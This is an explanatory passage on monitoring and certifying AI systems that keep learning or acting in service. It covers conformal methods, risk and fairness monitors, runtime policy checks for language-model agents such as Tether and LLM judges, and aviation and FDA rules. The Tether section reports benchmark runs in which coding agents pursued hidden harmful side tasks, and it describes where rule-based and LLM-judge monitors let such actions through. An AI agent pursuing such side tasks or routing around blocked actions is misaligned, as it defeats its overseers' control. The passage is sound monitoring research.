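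Other repairs give the calibration runs unequal weights, which restores the guarantee only to the extent that the weights are right. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weights to reduce the loss of coverage when data drift, for example by counting recent observations more heavily. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights runs by how much more likely they are in service than in training, and estimates that ratio from data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighting to systems that choose their own next data point and can shift the data further with each choice.

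### A promise about the average

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumptions about the data and promises less. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the failure allowance after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The target failure rate is $\alpha$, the allowance at step $t$ is $\alpha_t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss (an outcome outside the predicted range) and 0 for a success. With a target of 5% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.00475, which widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so nineteen successes offset one miss.

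Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, so the result still holds when the learner changes its weights. The proof works because the allowance can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so the allowance stops falling. In daily forecasts of stock-market volatility, the adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target through periods when a fixed allowance failed badly, including the 2008 crisis for Fannie Mae shares.

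The bound on the average tightens slowly. With the settings above, it allows the miss rate to be 19 percentage points from the target after 1,000 trips and 1.9 points after 10,000. Even when the average is exactly on target, the pattern of misses can be bad. A monitor could accept every possible outcome on nineteen of every twenty trips and none on the other, and so include the actual outcome exactly 95% of the time without predicting anything. More realistically, nearly all the misses could fall in the few hours a week when visitors walk through the warehouse.

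The method also requires the outcome of each prediction. If the monitor predicts a violation and the fallback takes over, the trace doesn't record what the learner would have done, so the warning can't count as correct or incorrect.

Later work makes the guarantee somewhat stronger. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods and drops an earlier assumption that nobody refits the model. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster after a change, although its coverage theorem still concerns the long run.

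There is also a limit to how tightly any method can control the average without making individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, compare such methods with an ideal forecaster whose chance of a miss is exactly right every time. Over 10,000 trips with a 5% allowance, the ideal forecaster misses about 500 times, give or take 22 by chance. A method that must keep its count closer to 500 than that has to make some of its ranges deliberately too wide or too narrow. Gui and colleagues proved that this distortion begins when the permitted deviation in the average must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Beyond that point, controlling the average more tightly makes the prediction for an individual trip less reliable, even when nothing in the warehouse is changing.

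### Monitoring the error rate

Statistics come closest to replacing a missing criterion when the requirement concerns many answers. For example, "the detector's error rate must not rise more than one percentage point above its tested rate" is an explicit criterion, and a monitor can check it if it has labels.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a test that raises an alarm when

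$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

$L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error in service so far, $U$ is an upper bound on the error before deployment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated increase. The test takes $L_t$ from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the engineers can check it as often as they like. If they recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence interval every evening, each new interval would add another chance of a false alarm.

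An average taken since deployment is slow to reflect a recent change. Suppose a detector makes mistakes on 1% of its first 10,000 images, then a bad update raises the rate to 10%. Even if the monitor knows every label, the average doesn't reach 2% until after another 1,250 images and 125 mistakes. To remedy this, the 2021 paper describes starting a new test at every step, so that some tests contain only recent data.

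True labels are usually scarce. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs no labels during deployment, for image classifiers that keep adjusting their weights in service. The monitor uses the classifier's uncertainty as a proxy for error. After each update to the classifier, it resets the uncertainty threshold using the same 1,000 labelled images from before deployment. It raised no alarm on unaltered images, and when heavy noise covered the images, it raised one in fewer than 25 steps with every learning method. It also detected the failure of a classifier that had learned so fast that it assigned every image to the same class.

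The false-alarm guarantee, which Schirmer and colleagues set at 20%, assumes roughly that the proxy flags correct answers no more often in deployment than it did on the labelled images, with some allowance for the mistakes it misses. The assumption mostly held in their experiments, but checking it requires the labels that the method was meant to do without. Uncertainty also failed as a proxy for learners that adjust only their last layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts until the researchers chose a different proxy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead combines true labels with synthetic ones.

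### Fairness in a stream of decisions

A fairness monitor also needs many decisions, and for some definitions of fairness it has to wait for their outcomes. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) replayed records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Their criterion, equalised odds, required the share of people rated high-risk to differ by no more than 10 percentage points between groups, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not.

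Estimates based on only a few cases can vary widely, so the monitor starts as if it had already processed 100 cases, half of them rated high-risk. If 8 of the first 10 real cases in a group are high-risk, its estimate is 58 out of 110, or 53%, instead of 80%. In a simulated hiring system that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, a monitor with a weaker starting assumption raised steady alarms after about 85 time steps. It raised none on a fair system.

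On the COMPAS records, the monitor could not give a verdict for two years, because the tool predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years and nobody counts as a non-reoffender until that time has passed. It then took less than a month to establish that the tool was unfair to African-American defendants. Baumeister and colleagues argue that the wait matters little for a tool that stays in use for a long time. That is reasonable if the tool stays the same, but if it kept learning, the first verdict would concern a version long out of use, as with the bank's five-year loans.

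A simpler criterion, demographic parity, compares only the rates of favourable decisions between groups, so a monitor can check it immediately. But a fair university can fail this test if women apply more often than men to the departments that reject most applicants of both sexes.

Decisions can also change the data. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) considers a system that divides limited resources among several places to discover incidents. Sending more resources to a place reduces later incidents there, and a monitor observes only the one history that the system's choices produced. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) shows how to estimate fairness from a single history, but it assumes that the process starts in its long-run distribution and that a bound is known on how fast the influence of its past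 fades. There is little reason to expect either assumption to hold for a learner that keeps changing its own behaviour.

### What a regret bound limits

Theorists of online learning have a guarantee designed for systems that never stop learning. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark, usually the best fixed policy in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\text{learner}) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi)$$

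A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average excess loss per step approaches zero. Suppose the loss on each trip lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for a collision, and regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 trips, the learner's total loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most 100, which averages 0.01 per trip but could mean 100 more collisions. The bound is also relative to the benchmark, so if the best available policy has 30 collisions, the learner may have 130.

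Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this goal permits "arbitrarily many (and arbitrarily costly) mistakes" as long as the average excess shrinks. Most algorithms designed for this goal learn by trying everything, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. They propose multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. A robot that is 99.99% safe on each trip has an excellent average, but its chance of completing 10,000 trips without a catastrophe is 37%.

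Their learner can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. It can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Its rate of questions and its total added risk compared with the mentor's then both approach zero as the planned period of operation grows.

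Even this stronger result cannot replace a monitor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that total regret shrinks with the length of the whole period, not from one step to the next, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's trip will be safer than today's. An observer can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was, so no trace can show whether the learner is staying within its bound. The theorem also compares the robot with its mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor regularly sends the robot too close to people.

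## Which limits can be written for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment, and then reading the results. The chatbot Tay could only post messages, and an agent's messages are just as hard to judge. But when an agent makes a payment, a monitor can read the amount and recipient before the payment goes through.

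### How agents change while the weights stay the same

Most agents run on a frozen model. What changes during a task is the context, the text that the model reads before each choice. It holds the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. With $\theta$ for the weights, $c_t$ for the context, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for its result,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

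Here the weights $\theta$ stay fixed while the agent runs, so they have no time index, unlike the warehouse robot's. Some agents save notes during one task and read them in the next, so a change can outlast the task. NVIDIA, whose OpenShell software confines agents, describes agents that install packages, learn new skills while running and start sub-agents. The supplier may also replace the model every few months, which makes the agent a series of frozen models.

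Part of the case for monitoring online learners also applies to language-model agents. An agent's behavior on Friday depends on every email it has read by then, and testers don't have those emails in advance. Two copies of the same agent with different stored notes can behave as differently as the night robot and the day robot. A monitor that checks actions needs no information about the notes or the weights.

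Other arguments are much weaker for language-model agents. Clearing the memory returns the agent to the state that engineers tested. If every task starts from that state and the tasks keep coming from the same source, past runs remain exchangeable with new ones, and a conformal margin stays valid until the next model release. Blocking an action also doesn't change the agent's weights, whereas the limiter on the NF-15B had to turn off the network's learning whenever it held a command back. The refusal does enter the agent's context, and the agent may then try something else. In OpenShell, it can propose a change to the policy, which a person has to approve.

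### One request, sorted into rules

Suppose the warehouse's manager tells an agent to "tidy my inbox and pay the invoices due". Limits on the payments are easy to write:

$$\Box\,\bigl(\text{pay}(r, x) \rightarrow r \in A \,\land\, x \le 2000 \,\land\, S + x \le 5000\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the recipient's account, $x$ is the amount in euros, $A$ is a list of approved accounts and $S$ is the total the agent has already paid today. This is a safety property, and the monitor can check it without a camera or person detector because every quantity in it comes from the payment request or the monitor's own records. The robot's momentum keeps it from stopping instantly, but a payment can be held, so a shield that checks the rule before releasing each payment prevents every violation.

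The rest of the request is more uneven:

| What the manager wants | A rule that a monitor can check | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No overspending | The caps in the formula | Whether the money was well spent |
| Payments only to suppliers | The account is on the approved list | Whether this supplier is owed this sum |
| No double payments | The agent pays each invoice number once | Whether two invoices bill the same work |
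| No late payments | The agent pays each recorded invoice by its due date | Whether the agent recorded every invoice |
| Payroll stays private | Nothing from the payroll folder leaves the company | Private facts kept elsewhere |
| No important message lost | The agent archives messages and never deletes them | Whether a message mattered |
| Only legitimate invoices paid | The amount matches a purchase order | Whether the goods arrived as ordered |

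A monitor can check the due-date rule because it has a deadline, but blocking actions won't get an invoice paid. The monitor has to warn the manager a day or two before the due date, so it needs the correct date. If a language model misreads the date on a scanned invoice, the monitor will use the wrong deadline, much as the detector's errors carry over to the warehouse monitor.

Nobody can write a general rule for whether a message mattered. Similarly, Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that without a formal notion of a bird, no formal method can prove that an app recognises birds. The archiving rule gets around this by making mistakes reversible. It is a good rule, but it doesn't prevent the harm when the manager finds a message from the tax office in the archive a month too late.

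A written rule can capture only part of what makes an invoice legitimate. Matching invoices to purchase orders works for pallets ordered in advance, but it fails for a plumber who came out at night to fix a burst pipe, because nobody wrote an order. Some invoices also look fine until someone disputes them weeks later.

### Rules about one action at a time

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. One example rule starts when the agent makes a financial transaction, checks whether the amount exceeds a threshold, and if so asks the user to confirm. The manager's €2,000 cap fits this form. *AgentSpec* applies the language to agents that run code, control robots and drive cars.

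OpenShell checks each action by the program that runs, the destination it contacts, and the method and path of the request. Its policies may change during a long job, because agents ask for new permissions. A manager who has approved nine such requests may not work out what the tenth one opens up. NVIDIA's policy prover, the subject of Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies formal logic to this problem. Its basic question is containment, whether the new policy permits only actions that the old one already permitted:

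$$\forall a:\; \text{new}(a) \rightarrow \text{old}(a)$$

A program called a solver searches for an action that breaks this formula. If none exists, the change has loosened nothing. If the solver finds one, such as an upload to an address that the old policy blocked, the manager can review it and decide whether to allow it. The check only compares the new policy with the old one, so it doesn't detect rules that were too loose from the start.

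OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an existing policy language. One reason, according to Raman (2026) in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine how they compare. Another is that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order and timing of actions.

The manager's formula shows why such rules are needed. The daily total $S$ depends on earlier payments, and the payroll rule also depends on earlier actions, because the agent may copy a payroll file on Monday and attach the copy to an email on Tuesday. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes both AgentSpec and OpenShell as stateless, meaning that the verdict on an action does not depend on what the agent did before. Both compete with the paper's own system, but the classification fits trigger-and-condition rules.

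### How Tether keeps track of data

Tether is a monitor for agents that work through a computer's command line. In Sistla and colleagues' running example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The monitor should permit the first upload and block the second, but the two commands are identical, so it can do this only if it has recorded the copy.

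Its memory has three parts. Every file and network address $r$ has a label $\sigma(r)$, which on the confidentiality scale is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. A second scale marks data as trusted or untrusted. The agent's context has a label of its own, $T$, and the monitor also records whether the agent has administrator rights. Tether describes everything an agent does with eleven abstract actions, each with a fixed effect on this memory. Slightly simplified, three of them are:

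| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read file $r$ | $T$ becomes $T \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
| Write to file $r$ | $\sigma(r)$ becomes $\sigma(r) \sqcup T$ |
| Copy file $r$ to $d$ | $\sigma(d)$ becomes $\sigma(r)$ |

On either scale, $\sqcup$ means the stricter of two labels. A policy rule consists of an action and a condition, such as "permit an upload only if the file's label is Public". One denial overrides any number of permissions. In the example, the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, so the second upload fails the condition. The same rule works after ten copies because each copy passes the label on.

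Copying a file does not change $T$ because the file's contents never reach the language model. Reading a file raises $T$, and nothing in the benchmark policy lowers it. If the manager marks the payroll folder as Sensitive and the agent opens it to answer a question about wages, the agent can't email an outside supplier for the rest of the task, even about pallets, because the policy doesn't track which words in an email came from where.

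The monitor also has to work out which abstract actions a command performs, even when the command contains only the name of a script. A component called Isolate therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact a server. It holds outgoing network requests until they are approved under the policy. If the policy permits everything, the changes take effect on the real machine. Otherwise, Isolate discards them. The warehouse robot's actions can't be checked this way because there is no disposable copy of the aisle in which to try them.

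System calls show which files a program read and wrote but not what it did with the contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats this as a data flow from the first to the second. This risks false alarms rather than missed flows.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean, a programming language whose proof checker can verify theorems about programs. They proved, among other general facts, that adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing denial. For their 24-rule benchmark policy, they proved seven invariants that hold for sequences of permitted actions of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any. They used a language model to look for the proofs and Lean to check them.

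The theorems cover only abstract actions. They don't prove that Isolate translates real commands into those actions correctly, so the researchers tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations and comparing Isolate's output with the known answer. The proof also takes the labels as given. If nobody marks the payroll folder as Sensitive, the payroll data could leak even though the theorems still hold.

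Tether has no abstract action for a payment, and Sistla and colleagues leave counts and rate limits to future work, so the manager would need something else for the daily total. Sistla and colleagues describe Amazon's Dogwood, which is a closer fit because it applies temporal logic to the history of an agent's tool calls.

### What Tether caught

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They kept the runs in which Tether could model every action. Of these, Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%).

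Of the 74 false alarms, 57 flagged actions that the rules were meant to stop. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected file that it had not been asked to touch, and in seven it contacted a server that was not declared in the task. The other 17 false alarms came from reading protected files, typically when a search of the whole disk opened every file on it.

The perfect score might not hold on new tasks, because the researchers developed the policy by running drafts on benchmark traces and revising the rules that did badly. The score also covers only what Tether can model. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs call for a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is harmful. Harmful runs are also far rarer in practice than in a benchmark, so most alarms would be false. If one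 run in a thousand were harmful, there would be about 47 false alarms for each real one.

### A language model as judge

The requirements left over from the manager's table are about content, which language models can read. The manager could write "pay only invoices that look legitimate" and have a second model judge each invoice, answering yes or no before the payment is made. The main appeal of such a judge is that it might flag a problem nobody wrote a rule for, such as the cleaning firm charging double its usual fee, which a list of approved accounts would miss.

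There is still no precise criterion. "Legitimate" means whatever the judge makes of the word, as "stop sign" meant whatever the specification network recognised. So the evidence has to come from measured errors. Sistla and colleagues ran Auto Mode, the judge in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on the same runs as Tether, using the model Claude Sonnet 5. They tried it with its default instructions and again with Tether's policy pasted in:

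| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Judge, default instructions | 91.6% | 35.3% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Judge, with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 14.7% | 1.7% | 3.5% |

When given the policy, the judge raised fewer false alarms than Tether overall. But it stopped slightly fewer harmful runs than it had without the policy, mainly because it sometimes permitted requests to addresses missing from the approved list, which a simple lookup would catch every time. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

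The comparison favours Tether in one respect, because the researchers excluded the runs that depend on content, the ones for which people would want a judge. A stronger model might also judge better, but when the supplier replaces the judge's model, the measured error rates no longer apply.

The manager can use both fixed rules and a judge. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), the announcement of a Microsoft talk, describes an open specification in which rules, classifiers and judges all return decisions in a common form for the agent's platform to enforce. Which check can overrule the others matters more than the format. If the judge can only add refusals, wrongly approving an invoice costs the manager at most €2,000, paid to an account already on the list, and such mistakes cost at most €5,000 in a day. If the judge can also lift the caps, there is no limit on how much a wrong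 approval could cost.

### Rules drafted by a language model

The manager can't write temporal logic but can say "don't pay anyone new, and check with me on the big ones". A model can turn that into a formal rule. This has an advantage over using a judge, because a person can read the draft rule before it takes effect and the finished rule gives the same verdict every time. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) built such a workflow in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet derives properties from plain-language requirements and a verification tool checks them.

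Good policies take people a long time to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took around five years to develop. They used a model to draft and revise Tether's policy, but each draft had to pass the benchmark runs and satisfy the seven invariants.

Without such checks, drafts are often well formed but don't mean what was intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects measurements of this problem. When one system translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, 89.5% of its statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else. In another benchmark, models described real software systems in a specification language, and their descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the actual code.

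A draft can go wrong in subtle ways. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a third study, in which a model had to formalise a false step in a calculation. The step started from $3^x = 5$ and gave the value of $3^{x+2}$ as 51 instead of 45. The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

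These figures come from mathematics and program code. Short payment rules should be easier, but one wrong word can still make a rule wrong. The manager wants the agent to ask if the amount is over €2,000 *or* the recipient is new. A draft that uses *and* instead also compiles, but it would let the agent send €50,000 to a known supplier without asking.

Using a second model to check the rule is unreliable. When models wrote specifications for programs in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, the drafts left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and model judges missed a quarter of these failures. Testing the rule on cases with known answers is more reliable, and the €50,000 payment would immediately show that the *and* is wrong. The Microsoft talk also covers ASSERT, a tool that generates test scenarios from plain-language requirements. The manager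 would still have to check that the scenarios describe what he or she meant.

### Cheap proofs need criteria too

Writing proofs used to take most of the effort in formal verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this task because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, so hallucinations do no harm. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented security proofs that its model Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

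The criteria for those proofs came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a property to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and took a few weeks. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

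"Does not crash" is an unusually convenient criterion because it can be applied to an image reader or a file compressor without specifying what either is for. So an image library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and it does not rule out other kinds of bugs.

Claude proved something stronger about zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian-language news site OpenNET, reports that the proof shows agreement with RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This theorem concerns what the code is for, and it was possible because engineers had written that down long before.

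Most software has no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should behave but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, of which the simplest worked best. Such a search can find bugs but can't show that none remain, and a prover can't check a program against a rule that hasn't been made explicit.

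Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for a verification company and have an interest in that conclusion, but the Anthropic project fits it well. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name which properties of which program they proved. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which no formula exists. Correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users.

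The manager's request includes limits from across that whole range. A prover could show that the payment rule never lets a day's total exceed €5,000, and the proof would hold after every model update because the rule doesn't depend on the model. The proof would also hold if a clerk added the wrong account to the approved list, so it wouldn't rule out payments to that account.

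## What do regulators require of systems that learn in service?

A company that wants to put a learning system into an aircraft or a hospital must first get a regulator's approval, and the regulator judges the design as it stands at that time. If the system then changes its own weights, it is no longer the system the regulator approved. Regulators and standards bodies have responded either by having developers state in advance how far the system may change, or by forbidding it to change in service at all.

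### Which software rules a learner can meet

In civil aviation, developers show that software is fit to fly by meeting the objectives in an industry standard, DO-178C, or its predecessor, DO-178B. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues checked which of these objectives would cause trouble for a flight controller that learns. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study, but the findings are not FAA policy.

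Their definition of an adaptive system requires active feedback, which rules out a table of preset responses. They also avoid the common description of such systems as nondeterministic. Their example controller is deterministic if someone knows its complete starting state, including everything it has learned.

The example is a composite of research and military designs. It compares the aircraft's response with a model of the expected response and calculates new control parameters on board. It starts using them only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. These are some of the results:

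| What the developer must show | Difficulty for the learning controller |
|---|---|
| Tests cover every requirement | They would also have to cover every learned state |
| The expected test results are correct | The right output depends on what the controller has learned |
| Tests have exercised all the code | The same code behaves differently with different parameters |
| The program stays within its time and memory limits | The worst case is harder to find |
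| The code follows the coding standards | Possibly none |

The third row shows why code coverage, which engineers rely on heavily, is weaker evidence for a system that keeps learning. Suppose one line of code multiplies an error by a learned gain $k$. A single test that runs this line is enough for 100% coverage. If $k$ was 0.5 during the test and later grows to 5, the aircraft may start to oscillate, and the test provided no evidence about its behavior at that gain.

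Wilkinson and colleagues wanted two techniques that did not exist in 2016. One would group learned states that behave alike into a small number of classes, so that one test could cover a whole class. The other would measure how many of those classes the tests had reached. They ran out of resources before finishing their table of objectives, so the table may understate the difficulties.

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that testing can't provide most of the assurance, so mathematical analysis has to. Developers should also limit the learning itself, by specifying when it may take effect, a known and verifiable range for each learned parameter, and a fallback for when a parameter leaves its range. They thought the existing rules could accommodate this without major change.

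### What a range on a parameter guarantees

Suppose the warehouse robot learns only one number, its braking power $b$, and uses it to decide when to slow down. Slowing from 4 m/s to 2 m/s takes $6/b$ metres. If the engineers restrict $b$ to between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², the braking distance the robot plans for will always be between 2.4 m and 4 m, and they can check that whole range before deployment.

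The range doesn't ensure that the robot has learned the right value. If the floor is wet and the true figure is 1.5, a robot that has learned 2.5 starts braking 1.6 m too late, and the range monitor raises no alarm. For a parameter that affects only efficiency, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest falling back to a fixed value, such as the midpoint of the range. When a controller depends on the parameter, they warn that even an error within the range can weaken the controller, and that the jump to the fallback value may itself be unsafe. With the midpoint of 2.0, the robot would still brake 1 m too late on a wet floor, so the fallback should be the cautious end of the range.

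Some designs learn the control settings directly. Wilkinson and colleagues say that setting bounds or providing a backup may then be infeasible, and the safety argument may depend entirely on analysis done before deployment. Their main recommendation is therefore hardest to follow for the designs that could help most after severe damage.

Network size is another obstacle. The NF-15B's network had 23 weights, and engineers could cap each of them. They could also set a range for each of a million weights, but verifying every combination within those ranges is much harder. Wei and Liu used similar weight intervals, and their checks were incomplete even on a small network.

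### A standard for bounding behaviour

Practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, describes a way to use learned weights without fully assuring them. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. F3269 sets out a version of the Simplex architecture for any "complex function", meaning one that conventional methods can't fully assure. The developer has to assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level the hazard requires, but can assure the complex function to a lower level. The practice is voluntary, so it helps an applicant only if the regulator accepts it for the project.

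*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with the usual one. NASA and the FAA funded the study. The researchers applied the monitor to the automatic landing function of a proposed electric aircraft, based on an Uber concept, that takes off and lands vertically.

One danger for such an aircraft is a vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. The limit for this danger is a region of horizontal and vertical speeds, and it doesn't depend on how the landing software works or whether it learns. Engineers also have to leave room for recovery, so Peterson and colleagues calculated the states from which the trusted controller could reach a target state within two seconds. The NF-15B's first table of flight limits had failed because it didn't leave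 that kind of room.

### Europe's proposed ban on learning in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". A supplier may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change, so each version stays frozen while in service.

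EASA would still require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them in service and keep records that investigators can trace. A frozen model therefore needs explicit criteria too, because its surroundings can change.

The draft is not yet law. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list a second proposal by the end of May 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described only the first proposal.

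Meanwhile, applicants can work from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance. In the March 2024 edition, EASA said it would not at first accept machine learning in software at the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels. It set a tighter limit for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA (2026) published a draft of the next edition in June and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, but this doesn't in itself allow online learning, since a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

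### A plan approved together with the device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again. Congress created an exception in December 2022. The FDA may now authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The agency's final guidance, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

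- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the score that a new version must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

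The device has to keep its intended use, and the manufacturer must not release a version that fails its test. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that the FDA authorised in February 2020. It shows nurses and other staff without specialist training how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA highlighted the product's use of a predetermined plan for future modifications. The manufacturer develops and tests each modification before it reaches patients.

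The test is the criterion here, and its details can change which versions pass. For example, a plan for a program that flags strokes on brain scans might require a new version to catch more than 90% of them. A version that catches 57 of 60 strokes scores 95%, but the lower end of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 86%. A version that catches 285 of 300 has the same score, but the lower end of its interval is about 92%. Both would pass if the plan applied the threshold to the raw score, but only the second would pass if the plan applied it to the lower end of the interval.

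Even the stricter test weakens if the program updates often. A version that catches exactly 90% of strokes has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 40 such versions, each on new scans, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Weekly updates would produce 40 versions in less than a year. A plan for a program that updates often therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or set a threshold that accounts for them.

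### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

Regulators have cleared some systems that learn in service, in a narrow sense. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The user enters only a body weight, and the dosing algorithm then adapts to that person's needs using glucose readings. Its parameters keep changing in service, so it fits the definition of an online learner. But the algorithm adjusts a dosing rule for one person, and engineers can reason about that rule in units of insulin.

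No well-known authorised device retrains a neural network by itself while treating patients. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" (frozen) algorithms. Its current guidance does allow plans for changes that software makes automatically. The obstacle is mostly practical, because the device would need reliable labels for recent patients to test each update against the plan. The stroke program, for example, would have to wait for a specialist's diagnosis.

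### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Unlike EASA's draft, the Act provides for some of these systems to keep learning after sale.

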